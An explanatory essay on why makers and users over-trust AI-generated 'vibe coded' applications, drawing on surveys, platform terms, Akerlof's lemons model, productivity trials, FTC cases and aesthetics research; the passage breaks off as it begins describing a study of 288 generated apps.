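# Why people trust AI-generated software that only appears to work

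## What vibe coding is and what it means to trust it too much

Vibe coding is a way of making software in which a person describes a program to an AI system in ordinary language, runs what the system produces and judges it by how it behaves, without reading the code. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term in a social media post in February 2025 for a kind of programming in which you "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every change the AI proposed and no longer read the diffs, which show the lines that have changed. He pasted error messages into the chat without comment. When the AI could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He thought all this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects" and said only that the results mostly worked.

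The term soon came to cover more than the original post described. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a review of security research, uses it for any development in which natural language is the main interface and an AI does a growing share of the work, with more or less human review depending on the tool. That definition is too broad for a question about trust because it includes both people who read the code and people who do not. A professional who reads and tests an AI-written function before adding it to a product has examined the code itself, whereas someone who only opens the finished page in a browser has just briefly seen how it behaves.

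Neither the share of code that an AI wrote nor the programmer's skill is enough to tell which of these happened. In March 2025 the startup investor Y Combinator reported that a quarter of the companies in its latest batch had codebases that were 95% AI-generated, but we can't tell from that figure whether the founders read the code. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, vibe coded a visualisation tool for a hobby audio project because he knew little of the programming language Python, and said so in the project's notes.

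### From a request to a published application

People without a programming background usually vibe code on an app-building platform such as Lovable, Replit, Bolt or Base44, which turns a written request into a running application. Suppose the owner of a dog-grooming salon asks for an application that lets customers book appointments online and shows her the week's bookings on one page. The platform combines her request with other information the AI model needs, such as earlier messages and existing files. The model then plans the application and writes the code. In the systems that Jha and colleagues describe, it can also run commands, install ready-made software packages and query a database. When a build or a test fails, the error message goes back to the model, which tries again. The owner doesn't need to follow any of this. She gets a preview, which is a working copy of the application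 in her browser.

She clicks through it, finds that the week starts on Sunday, and types that it should start on Monday. A new version appears. She may do this five times or fifty. Eventually she presses a button to publish, the platform puts the application at a public web address, and real customers start typing their names and phone numbers into it.

Her request mentioned two things, but the code had to handle many more, such as two customers taking the same slot in the same second, one customer trying to read another's phone number, and the clocks changing overnight. She did not ask about these cases or see them in the preview, so they were left to the model's code, which might handle them well or badly. This is the gap between apparent correctness, which means that an application looks right and works when someone tries it a few times, and actual correctness, which means that it does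 what it should for all the inputs, users and conditions it will meet.

Jha and colleagues sort the uses of AI coding tools into six levels of autonomy, numbered from zero to five, according to what the human still has to approve. At the lowest level, the human approves every suggested line before it enters the file. At level three, an AI agent runs commands by itself while the human supervises the session. At level four, the agent plans, builds and tests without step-by-step approval, and the human approves only the outcome, such as a deployed app. The salon owner works at about that level, perhaps without knowing that there are others. A single decision about whether to accept the software now replaces the judgements a programmer would once have made over weeks of writing and reading code.

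Some people who say they vibe code still pay attention to the code. For *Vibe coding*, which they call the first empirical study of the practice, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) started with 35 YouTube and Twitch videos and analysed five in detail. In those five, which total about eight and a half hours, people thought aloud while building something reasonably serious, such as a site that tailors job applications for international students and takes payments. They repeatedly prompted the tool, skimmed the new code, tried the application and occasionally edited by hand, and they built up their trust in the tool through repeated checking. But all of them could program. Sarkar and Drosos dropped a planned comparison with non-programmers because they found none in the videos. People may also take more care in front of an audience than they would alone. The study is useful evidence about how programmers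 vibe code, but it offers very little about the salon owner.

### Who makes the applications and who uses them

The salon owner is the maker, the person who asked the AI for the application. She knows what she asked for and that an AI wrote the result. Her customers may know neither. They see an ordinary booking page, which may not show whether a software firm, a relative or a language model produced it.

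Sometimes the person who makes an application is also its only user. The journalist Kevin Roose, who vibe coded several small applications early in 2025, called them "software for one". If the maker misjudges such a program, the maker suffers the consequences. When a program is published, strangers live with the consequences of a judgment they had no say in.

The companies' own figures for vibe coding are large. Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) reports more than 60 million projects between the platform's launch in November 2024 and August 2026. *How did Lovable grow so fast?* (Verna, 2026) reports that by November 2026 people were starting 1.2 million new projects a week, nearly twice the average rate up to August. Verna, who is responsible for growth at the company, also reports more than a billion visits a month to Lovable-built applications, or about two hundred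 for every new project. However, many projects surely never get past the first preview, and the number of visits is not the number of people. Replit operates on a similar or larger scale. *Inside Replit's New Sandbox Engine, Part 1* (Abdulhussein, 2026) reports "hundreds of millions of projects", but Replit hosted hand-written code for years before it offered AI, so that figure doesn't measure vibe coding alone.

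Who builds, and for what purpose, is more telling than the totals. Stan (2026), in *Lovable*, reported the company's figure that 80% of its builders are non-technical. In Lovable's user survey, nearly eight in ten said they were building a business or side project that they hoped to earn money from, and more than a third of those already did. That means roughly a quarter of the people surveyed were already earning money from what they built. Lovable published the survey result while announcing a funding round, so readers might discount it somewhat, but it still suggests that many people are building more than throwaway weekend projects.

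### Trust, reliance and reliability

In everyday speech, people confuse trust, reliance and reliability. Trust is an attitude, the maker's belief that the application will do what it should. Reliance is behaviour, such as when the salon owner publishes her booking page, puts away the paper diary and lets customers enter their details. Reliability is a property of the software, measured by how often it does the right thing across the situations in which it is used. Any of the three can change without the others. The salon owner may rely on a booking page she half distrusts because she can't easily answer the phone with wet hands, or she may think highly of an application and never use it. Her opinion doesn't affect what the code does when two customers pick the same slot.

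Over-trust means relying on a system more than its reliability justifies, and under-trust means relying on it less. Calibrated trust is confidence that matches how often the system is correct. To measure any of these, someone needs a set of items whose correctness they have established independently. Suppose a maker receives 20 small applications. Experts have checked them and found 15 correct and 5 defective, but they do not tell her. She tries each one, states how likely she thinks it is to be correct, and accepts or rejects it.

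| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Defective | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 20 |

One measure of over-trust is the share of defective items that a person accepts. She accepts 4 out of 5, or 80%. The corresponding measure of under-trust is the share of correct items that a person rejects. She rejects 3 out of 15, or 20%, so she shows both over-trust and under-trust.

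The other measure is based on what she said rather than what she did. It subtracts the percentage of applications that are correct from her average stated confidence. If her confidence averaged 90% and 75% of the applications are correct, the gap is plus 15 percentage points, which is over-trust. If her confidence averaged 60%, the gap would be minus 15 points, which is under-trust. Because the measure uses averages, she could be certain about the defective applications and doubtful about the sound ones and still have a gap near zero. A stricter test of calibration compares confidence with correctness separately at each level of confidence. For example, nine in ten of the applications she called 90% likely to be correct should be correct.

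She accepted 80% of the defective applications in the table and 80% of the correct ones. Of the 16 she kept, 12 (75%) are correct, the same share as if she had kept all 20 without looking. Her trials may have felt like checking, but they did not help her tell good applications from bad. Both rows of the table are needed to show this, because someone who rejects every application also lets no defects through, without showing good judgement.

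People can also accept defective software even when their confidence in it is accurate. Suppose a colleague says "75%" about each of 20 applications, 15 of which work, and accepts them all. The gap between confidence and actual success rate is zero, yet every defect gets through. If the applications are party invitations, this may be sensible, because the colleague knows that one in four will fail, a failure does little harm, and inspection would take an afternoon. If they hold medical records, the same behaviour is reckless, even though the confidence is just as accurate. A high rate of accepted defects is therefore a warning sign, but an experiment that records only what people accepted can't show whether they misjudged the software or judged it well and took the risk.

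### What developers say about trusting AI

Opinion surveys measure only attitudes, and mostly those of people who can program. The largest recent survey, by the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow (2026), gathered 30,903 responses from 169 countries. It asked how much people trust the output of AI tools or agents in their work, and 14,304 answered that question. Of these, 48% said they trust it when they can easily verify it. Another 16% trust it only for low-risk tasks, and 16% trust it for many tasks but not for important work decisions. 12% do not trust it for most of their work, and only 7% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions.

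Stack Overflow's claim that these answers show a huge increase in trust, from 31% in 2025 to more than 87% in 2026, does not hold because the question changed. The 87% includes everyone who expressed any trust at all. In 2025, developers rated their trust in the accuracy of AI output, and 46% said they distrusted it, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). The 2026 question offered answers with conditions attached, so a developer who believes nothing from an AI until she has checked it would count as trusting, though she might well have ticked "distrust" the year before. The sample is also not random, because people who use Stack Overflow often are more likely to see the survey, as Our World in Data notes.

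Meanwhile, these same developers use AI heavily. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. In 2025, 46% distrusted the accuracy of AI output, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a quarter of them were using tools whose accuracy they distrusted. In 2026, 73% of those who used coding assistants or agents used them every day, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

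A draft that is wrong one time in three is still worth having if its reader can spot the error in a minute. Developers seem to consider this when deciding where to rely on AI. Of those who develop with AI, 67% use it to generate code in areas they already know and 61% to find bugs, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Daws (2026) reported in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* that many firms still check AI-written code manually before release.

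The survey cannot rule out less reassuring explanations. Developers may have to use the tool because of a deadline or an employer. People may also express caution when asked about AI in general, but accept a particular application with little scrutiny after seeing it work on the screen.

People also mean different things by verifying. A developer who trusts AI output "when I can easily verify it" may mean reading the function and running tests on it. The salon owner cannot read the function, so if she gave the same answer, she would probably mean that she had made a booking on the page and seen it appear in the calendar.

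## What sellers promise and what a buyer can find out

Until the salon owner has an app to try, she has only the seller's word for what she will get. In *Turn your ideas into apps in minutes*, an undated advertising page, Lovable promises, "If you can describe it, you can build it." Lovable tells her to brief the AI as she would brief a developer. It promises to create the screens, the server side, the login system and the database, so that her idea has "production-ready foundations from the start". Programmers use "production" to mean the live version of an application, which real customers use. Anthropic, whose Claude models work inside Lovable, also claims in *App building platform*, an undated page, that Lovable "empowers anyone" to build and run an app.

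In the contract she accepts by using the service, Lovable is much more cautious. Its *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on August 28, provide the platform and everything its AI produces "as is". Lovable does not guarantee that the service will be secure or free of errors, that the AI's output will be accurate or suit her purpose, or even that it will "build, repair, complete, or improve any application or project". Lovable tells her not to rely on the output "without independent review and testing", which are her responsibility alone.

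A professional developer could accept that division of labour. But the advertisement is aimed at people who can describe an application but can't write one, and the contract leaves the review to them. The salon owner would have to hire someone to do an independent review, which is the expense she came to the platform to avoid.

Some of the warnings are specific enough to act on. On a standard plan, makers agree not to enter payment card data, bank account numbers, government identity numbers, biometric data or health information protected by US privacy law. They also agree not to rely on the AI's output for medical, legal, financial or safety-related purposes without appropriate safeguards. Names and phone numbers for dog-grooming appointments are fine. If the owner asked for a page that stored card numbers to charge people who miss appointments, she would probably break the terms, but she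 would know that only if she had read them.

Lovable limits its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except where the law forbids such a limit. The limit would be $300 for a customer paying $25 a month and zero for one on the free plan. Customers also pay for failed attempts, because every AI action uses credits, the platform's prepaid units, even when the output is wrong. Lovable refunds credits only where the law requires it.

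Software companies, including good ones, commonly sell "as is" because a small bug in a cheap product can cause a loss thousands of times its price. The disclaimer determines who bears a loss. It isn't an admission that the software is defective, and nobody can work out a defect rate from it. "Production-ready foundations" may also be a fair description of the hosting and the login system, without covering what the owner's application does with them.

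Lovable gives makers some ways to check their software. Stan lists a mode for reading and editing all the code, and a security scan that looks for vulnerabilities when they publish. Only the scan is much use to someone who can't read code. Outsiders also publish warnings. freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, has a guide to using Lovable responsibly that includes a warning about code that "works in a demonstration but falls apart in real life".

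The advertising page is evidence of what Lovable promises, but not of whether the promise makes anyone trust the product more. The company's growth can't settle that, because people may sign up after a friend shows them something that worked. They may also discount this advertising as they discount other advertising. A fair test would show the page to a random half of a group of makers and a plain description of the same platform to the other half, then ask everyone to judge the same applications, some of them known to be defective. If the people who saw the page accepted more of the defective applications, the advertising would have increased their over-trust. Without such a comparison, advertising is only a plausible cause of over-trust.

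### Why hidden quality is hard to sell

The economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper "The Market for 'Lemons'" explains how good products can disappear from a market even though buyers would pay for them. His example was used cars. The seller usually knows whether a car is a lemon, American slang for a bad one, while the buyer sees only its appearance.

Suppose salon owners buy booking applications from small software firms. A sound application is worth $1,000 to an owner and costs $700 to make, because someone has to work out how to handle double bookings and decide who may see whose phone number. A defective one is worth $200 and costs $100 to make. The two kinds look the same in a preview, and half of the applications on sale are sound.

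1. An owner who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, which is $600.
2. At that price a firm loses $100 on every sound application and earns $500 on every defective one.
3. Firms that make sound applications leave the market or start making the other kind.
4. Owners learn that only defective applications are left, and now pay no more than $200.

Every owner who would have paid $1,000 for something that costs $700 to make goes without it, and this can happen even if nobody lies.

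If a share *s* of the applications is sound, owners will pay up to 200 + 800*s* dollars for one. That covers the $700 cost of a sound application as long as *s* is at least 62.5%, so a market in which most products are good can survive. But firms still have an incentive to sell defective applications. If 80% of applications are sound, the price is $840, and a firm earns $140 on a sound one and $740 on a defective one.

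App-building platforms only partly fit Akerlof's model. His seller knows which cars are bad, whereas Lovable, with more than a million new projects a week, is unlikely to have examined the salon owner's application any more than she has. But it can learn much more easily than she can how often applications like hers fail, and it decides how much to spend on making failures rarer. Every customer can see within minutes that the preview is faster or the standard design more attractive, but hardly anyone will notice if Lovable's engineers stop one salon customer from reading another's phone number. Even a company that cares about both kinds of improvement will therefore win more customers with the visible ones. This is a prediction from incentives, and it doesn't establish how any particular platform divides its engineers' time.

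Akerlof pointed out that markets develop remedies, among them guarantees and brand names. Lovable sells monthly and annual subscriptions, and a disappointed customer can decline to renew. This gives the company a stronger reason to fix faults that customers notice than faults they don't. If a stranger copies the salon's customer list, the owner may never find out, and her customers are unlikely to connect nuisance calls the following year with her booking page. Sometimes an outsider makes such a failure public, as security researchers did in 2025 with a database flaw in Lovable-built applications. The threat to its reputation then gives the company a reason to act, but only after people's data has been exposed.

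A guarantee can help buyers identify sound software before they buy it, because it costs the maker of a bad product more than the maker of a good one. But it has to be large enough. Suppose a sound application costs $700 to make and fails 2% of the time, while a defective one costs $100 to make and fails 40% of the time. If a firm charges $1,000 and refunds the price after a failure, refunds average $20 on a sound application and $400 on a defective one. The firm earns an average of $280 on the sound application and $500 on the defective one, so selling defective software is still more profitable. If it has to pay $3,000 after a failure, it earns $240 on a sound application and loses $300 on a defective one. Only a firm with sound software would offer that guarantee, so buyers could tell the two apart by the guarantee alone.

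Lovable makes no such offer, and it caps its liability at no more than a refund of a year's fees. This is reasonable in some respects, since Lovable doesn't control what makers ask for and depends on outside companies for hosting and AI models. If it did make the offer, a maker could ask for something absurd, publish the result and claim the money. But the offer might have helped customers judge the product's quality.

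That leaves independent tests, and every buyer can use the results of one good test. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, described the case of Workado, a company that advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing on general-purpose writing found it was 53% accurate. Anyone could have discovered the problem in a few minutes by trying the tool on ten texts of known origin, but people bought it for texts whose origin they did not know. A detector that is right 53% of the time has less than one chance in 500 of getting all ten right. Chris Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, made a point close to Akerlof's when he said that misleading claims about AI make it harder for legitimate providers to reach customers.

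An equivalent test of an app-building platform would take much more work. Testers would have to commission many applications, check each for defects that ordinary use doesn't reveal, and start again whenever the platform changed its AI model.

### Sincere demonstrations and honest testimonials

Without such tests, buyers watch demonstrations and listen to other customers, both of which can mislead even when everyone is honest. Suppose a platform produces a good booking application in six attempts out of ten. The presenter chooses a request that has worked before and records the demonstration again if it goes badly. The audience sees an application that the AI did build, but has no way of knowing that four in ten attempts fail.

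Testimonials go through a similar filter. If only one in a thousand of Lovable's 60 million projects delighted its maker, there could still be 60,000 honest, enthusiastic testimonials, and readers couldn't tell from them how the other projects had gone. People also tend to write testimonials just after launching something, before a clock change or two customers trying to book the same slot could expose a bug.

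Lovable advertises that it is "trusted by teams at leading companies", which may well be true. Those companies also employ engineers who can read the code, and they may be using the platform for prototypes that no customer will touch. The salon owner can choose the same platform without having any of the checks that made it a sensible choice for those companies.

Many testimonials are about speed, such as a customer's claim that AI saved them weeks. The customer did the work only with AI, so they have to guess how long it would have taken without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) compared work with and without AI in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks from large software projects that they had worked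 on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers had defined the tasks before this decision, so the AI couldn't change what counted as a task.

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to need 76 minutes with it. After the study, they believed they had needed 80. They had actually needed 119, with a margin of error from 102 to 139. Becker and colleagues also asked economists and machine-learning experts for forecasts, which were further off than the programmers' at 61 and 62 minutes.

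The trial was small, the participants reported their own working times, and fewer than half had used the main AI coding tool before. They were also hard for an AI to help, since they knew their projects intimately and the projects had strict standards, whereas the salon owner's alternative to AI is no application at all. The trial also didn't measure whether anybody accepted faulty code. It is still relevant to testimonials, because it shows that competent people with nothing to sell can be wrong about whether a tool made them faster or slower, even when they did the work themselves.

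The slowdown did not appear in METR's second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. The margins of error ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both results are consistent with no effect.

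By then, programmers' reluctance to work without AI had become a worse problem for the experiment than its margins of error. Some declined to take part for that reason, at a time when METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had not submitted tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The tasks that AI would have shortened most were therefore missing. METR (2026) concluded that the true saving was probably larger, but that its data were very weak evidence of how large, and it is redesigning the study.

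A reanalysis of the same data suggests that programmers may have had some idea of where AI would help, even if they are poor at judging by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a saving of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those where the programmers had predicted a substantial saving.

Self-reports have meanwhile grown much more enthusiastic. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers what AI did for them. The median answer was that they worked three times as fast, but that the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. These answers can both be true, since someone who builds a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week adds little value if the project hardly needed one.

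The survey also shows signs of exaggeration. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could look at the published work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain in value.

Writing code faster also shifts some of the work to code review. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 firms and found that AI coding tools made programmers more productive, but not all of the gain reached finished software. With AI agents, the obstacle was code review. Reviews took longer and had more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from the volume of code at Anthropic that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective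 output there, though others at METR dispute this. Kwa assumed that a line of code is as good as it was before 2025. In a firm with reviewers, somebody finds out whether that is true. The salon owner sees the speed on the first afternoon, but she has no reviewer, so nobody does the checking the application needs.

### What regulators do about exaggerated claims

A buyer who can't check a claim might hope that a regulator has. American lawyers call exaggerated claims about AI products "AI-washing", by analogy with greenwashing. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen such FTC cases between 2024 and May 2026. Seven of the last eight concerned claims made to other businesses, so the agency has been protecting customers like a salon owner buying for her salon.

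The FTC appears to have brought no case against a coding tool or an app-building platform. Its existing cases concern more specific claims. Cox Media Group and two smaller firms sold an AI service that supposedly picked up conversations from people's devices and used them to target advertisements. According to the FTC, they were really reselling email lists from data brokers. In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring the three firms to pay $930,000 in total. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes the case of FBA Machine, which guaranteed income from online shops run with AI-powered software and, according to the FTC, took more than $15 million from its customers. Air AI made similar promises to entrepreneurs and small businesses. Its settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC says the operators can't afford that and will pay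 $50,000.

Each of these cases involved something that could be checked, such as whether the service listened to anybody or whether customers earned the money. Workado had published a percentage, and the FTC's final order bars it from advertising the accuracy of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence. It is much harder to think of a measurement that would refute "production-ready foundations" or "If you can describe it, you can build it". If a platform advertised that 98% of its applications had no security flaws, its customers and the regulator could test that claim. Companies therefore run less legal risk with vague praise, which also gives buyers the least information.

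Federal policy since 2025 has sharpened this focus on definite falsehoods. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel those that unduly burden AI innovation. In December the agency cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service that customers could use to generate fake product reviews. It reasoned that a tool is not unlawful merely because somebody might misuse it. By the same logic, an app-building platform would not be deceptive just because some of its users publish applications that leak data, but it could still be liable for false statements about what its own product does.

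In July 2026 the FTC issued a draft policy statement that comes closer to addressing the gap between Lovable's advertising and its terms. As DiResta summarises it, wrong output from an AI system does not by itself break the law, but a company may be deceiving its customers if it misrepresents how likely wrong output is. A company can correct customers' expectations with a clear and prominent disclosure, but not in the fine print or the terms of service. The passage on disclosure concerns AI systems that pursue aims their users don't expect, so it does not directly cover a warning about bugs. If the FTC applied the same reasoning to bugs, a platform could not rely on a sentence in its terms about "independent review and testing" to correct a misleading advertisement.

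The FTC's power to bring false-advertising cases before its own administrative judges is also in some doubt. A federal appeals court ruled in 2026 that the agency must bring them in the ordinary federal courts. The case was about tax software advertised as "free". The ruling binds only one region of the country, but Simpson Thacher (2026), a law firm, expects companies elsewhere to raise the same objection.

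The advertising industry also polices itself, through a body called the National Advertising Division. *AI Claims Under the Microscope*, by another law firm, Kilpatrick, describes the division's inquiry into SafelyYou, which advertised that its AI system for care homes detected falls "with over 99% accuracy". The division opened the case itself, without waiting for a competitor to complain, as it often does with health and safety claims that consumers can't easily vet. The salon owner would find it just as hard to vet whether a booking page will keep customers' phone numbers private, but Lovable's advertising makes no health claim and gives no percentage.

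## Judging an application by how it looks

As soon as the preview opens, the salon owner can see that her application has soft colours, a neat weekly calendar and buttons that line up. She will need longer to find out whether it is easy to use, and she may never find out whether one customer can read another's phone number.

People often guess at hidden qualities from visible ones. A diner who finds a restaurant's toilet dirty has some reason to worry about the kitchen, because the same staff probably clean both. The guess is reasonable as long as the visible and hidden qualities have a common cause, which here is how much the staff care about cleaning.

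People also make this kind of guess where there is no common cause. Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar (2000), in *What is beautiful is usable*, suggest three ways this could happen with software. People may generally believe that products designed well in one respect are designed well in others. An early impression of beauty may influence later judgements, which psychologists call the halo effect. Or a pleasing design may put people in a better mood, which makes them judge everything else more kindly.

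Research on how people judge each other suggests that the halo effect of good looks is stronger for some traits than others. According to a review that Tractinsky and colleagues describe, people strongly expect attractive strangers to be socially skilled, have a weaker expectation that they are intelligent, and don't expect them to have more integrity than anyone else. If people judge software similarly, an attractive booking page might seem easy to use but no more likely to keep phone numbers safe.

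### Attractive screens and apparent ease of use

In the classic experiment, described in *Apparent Usability vs. Inherent Usability*, Kurosu and Kashimura (1995) asked 26 people, mostly designers and engineers, to arrange the same cash machine keys and displays on a screen in the way they thought best. Then 252 students rated the 26 layouts from 1 to 10 for how beautiful and how easy to use they looked. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.589, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

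Kurosu and Kashimura, who worked at Hitachi's design centre, also collected seven rules that designers follow to make such machines easier to use. One was to keep the cancel key away from the number keys. Six of the seven had little to do with how easy the layouts looked to use. The exception was the arrangement of the number keys, which had a correlation of 0.730 with apparent ease of use.

Nobody used these machines, so the experiment measured the students' expectations of how easy they would be to use. It compared those expectations with designers' rules, not with anyone's speed or mistakes, so we can't tell from it whether the students guessed wrong. The correlation also doesn't show that beauty made the machines seem easy to use, because a tidy arrangement may make a machine look both beautiful and easy to use.

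Tractinsky (1997), in *Aesthetics and Apparent Usability*, repeated the experiment in Israel, expecting a weaker link in a culture that seemed to care less about aesthetics than Japan's. Among 104 engineering students, the correlation between ratings of beauty and ease of use was 0.921. Students who gave both ratings at once might have repeated the first number, so a second group of 81 rated beauty and ease in separate rounds. A third group of 108 did the same on individual computers, with the layouts in random order. The results were similar each time. The correlations use each layout's average score, which smooths out disagreement between students, so they probably overstate how closely any one student's two ratings agreed.

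Three years later, Tractinsky and colleagues let people use the machine. They asked 132 engineering students to rate nine of the layouts, and gave each student one that he or she had rated high, medium or low for beauty. They excluded eight students who saw little difference between the best and worst layouts. The remaining 124 did 11 tasks, such as checking a balance or withdrawing cash. For about half of them, the researchers deliberately made the machine awkward to use. It paused for an extra nine seconds per task on average, some buttons did not respond to the first press, and one shortcut was missing. The average task took 37.5 seconds on the awkward machine and 23.5 on the normal one.

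Afterwards, students who had used a layout they found beautiful rated the machine as easier to use, even after a statistical correction for how easy they had expected it to be. The machine's awkwardness had no detectable effect on the ratings. The higher ratings did not reflect better performance, because students worked no faster with a beautiful layout.

This is the strongest evidence here that people can see software working badly and still judge it by its looks. But the tasks took only four to seven minutes, the participants were all engineering students, and each gave a single rating for ease of use. Each participant also used only one version of the machine, so those given the awkward version couldn't compare it with the normal one. Some may have blamed the delays on a slow bank rather than on the screen.

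### Experiments in which looks made no difference

Later researchers also varied looks and ease of use separately, and several found no such effect. *Is beautiful really usable?* (Tuch, Roth and colleagues, 2012) compared four versions of an online shop that combined an attractive or unattractive design with good or poor usability. Eighty people each searched for items in one version. Looks did not affect how usable they thought the shop was, but usability affected how attractive they found it. People who found the shop frustrating rated its appearance lower.

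Grishin and Gillan (2019), in *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability*, studied whether a website's looks affect how usable people find it over repeated use. They made four versions of a website for patients of an imaginary medical practice. The less usable versions had vague menu labels, small text and longer routes to each page. On four consecutive days, 117 people looked up a test result, checked a bill and made an appointment. Usability affected people's ratings of how usable the site was, but looks did not. Grishin and Gillan had expected looks to affect the ratings at first and then matter less.

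Sauer and Sonderegger (2022), in *Visual aesthetics and user experience*, ran a longer test with an expensive coffee machine. They covered one machine in plain black foil and another in a messy pattern that people in a pilot study had disliked. To make the machine harder to use, they made the screen too bright to read easily and replaced labels such as "Espresso" with numbers. Over seven weekly visits, 110 people carried out 21 tasks. The machine's looks had no effect on how usable participants found it, but participants rated the harder machine as less usable and less attractive.

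The earlier experiment still has support despite these three. Sauer and Sonderegger count a considerable number of experiments in which better looks raised usability ratings, on products including mobile phones and websites, and a smaller number in which they didn't. In some, the effect disappeared once people had used the product for a while. Tuch and colleagues point out that their poor version was very poor, which may have reduced the influence of looks. The effect therefore seems most likely when people have used a product only briefly and haven't run into serious trouble. Many makers are in that position when they look at a preview.

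These experiments all measured ease of use, which people can feel for themselves within minutes. Trust is a different judgement, and the best-known figure on it comes from the Stanford Web Credibility study, which asked people to judge websites. *UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) reports that 46% of users' comments on credibility in that study mentioned a site's look and feel.

That figure counts only the reasons people wrote down, which may not be their real reasons, and a comment that mentions the design may mention other things too. It also doesn't show whether the people who went by appearances were wrong. The study dates from the early years of the web, when a good-looking site took a lot of work, and an organisation that could afford a designer could often afford someone to check the facts.

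### What polish is worth when it is nearly free

Before AI could generate applications, a polished one usually meant that somebody had spent days or weeks on it. A firm that spaced its buttons carefully had often taken some care to prevent double bookings too, since the same people and budget were behind both. Polish therefore gave buyers some evidence that the software worked, though never strong evidence, because a careless firm could always hire a good designer.

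The salon owner now gets the polish with her first preview, whether or not the code behind it handles double bookings. Fluent writing has lost some of its value as evidence for the same reason. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much difference this can make. Let *p* be the share of all applications that are sound, *a* the share of sound applications that look polished, and *b* the share of defective ones that do. Then the share of polished applications that are sound is

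*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group contains 100 sound and 100 defective applications. In the past, 80 of the sound ones and 30 of the defective ones would have looked polished. Now 95 of the sound ones and 90 of the defective ones would. The share of polished applications that are sound would therefore have fallen from 73% to 51%.

| | Polished and sound | Polished and defective | Share of polished ones that are sound |
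|---|---|---|---|
| When polish took effort | 80 | 30 | 73% |
| When polish is nearly free | 95 | 90 | 51% |

Sound applications used to be about 2.7 times as likely as unsound ones to look polished, so a polished look would have raised a buyer's confidence that an application was sound from 50% to 73%. That ratio has fallen to just under 1.1, so the same look should now raise confidence only from 50% to 51%. If the ratio were exactly 1, a polished look would be no evidence that an application is sound.

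A salon owner who still judges software by what she learned in the earlier period about how good software looks will be about 21 percentage points too confident in polished applications. This can happen even if she isn't gullible, because her rule was reasonable when she learned it and she can't see from the screen that it has stopped working.

A rough appearance is still a bad sign in this example. Of the 15 applications that don't look polished, only 5 are sound. But a buyer who rejects all 15 avoids only 10 of the 100 defective applications, whereas rejecting every unpolished application would once have avoided 70.

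Polished AI-generated applications may still be sound in most cases. If 90% of all applications were sound, a polished one would be sound about 90% of the time, and the owner would be right to feel confident. But she would have just as much reason for confidence before seeing the application, because her confidence would rest on the general record of applications like hers, which she can't learn from how hers looks.

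AI tools also still differ in polish more than the example assumes. In August 2025, Jung and colleagues had ten of them each build 30 websites and simple web applications from the same written briefs, though one tool needed shortened versions. They asked 194 designers, developers and researchers to compare pairs of results for the same brief, without knowing which tools had made them, and to choose the one they would be more likely to deliver to a client. Across 4,075 comparisons, Orchids had the highest win rate, at 67.5%. Lovable came third with 54.8%, and Replit came last with 38.9%.

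So appearance still differs between platforms. Jung and colleagues suspect that this comes from things like the platforms' template libraries, image sources and the way they process requests. A platform supplies these to every customer, so the salon owner may learn something about the platform's design team from an elegant page, but very little about whether the code for her application is right.

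There may still be a weak connection between looks and function. Jung and colleagues noticed, but did not measure, that the tools with the best designs also produced more working controls and fewer broken states. One would expect this if a well-run company does both jobs well. UI-Bench deliberately leaves out code quality, and none of its briefs asked for a login system, so it doesn't test who can read whose data. The experts had to view each page in full before choosing it for a client, but they did not have to complete a task with it.

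### Which AI-generated applications people trusted

In *From Prompt to Product* (Ortiz, Hill and colleagues, 2025), a larger group of ordinary users did have to complete tasks. The researchers wrote 96 requests for applications in healthcare, law, property, finance, government and education, some short on detail and others very specific. In September 2025 they gave each request once to Replit, Bolt and Google's Firebase Studio, without asking for any corrections, and got 288 applications.

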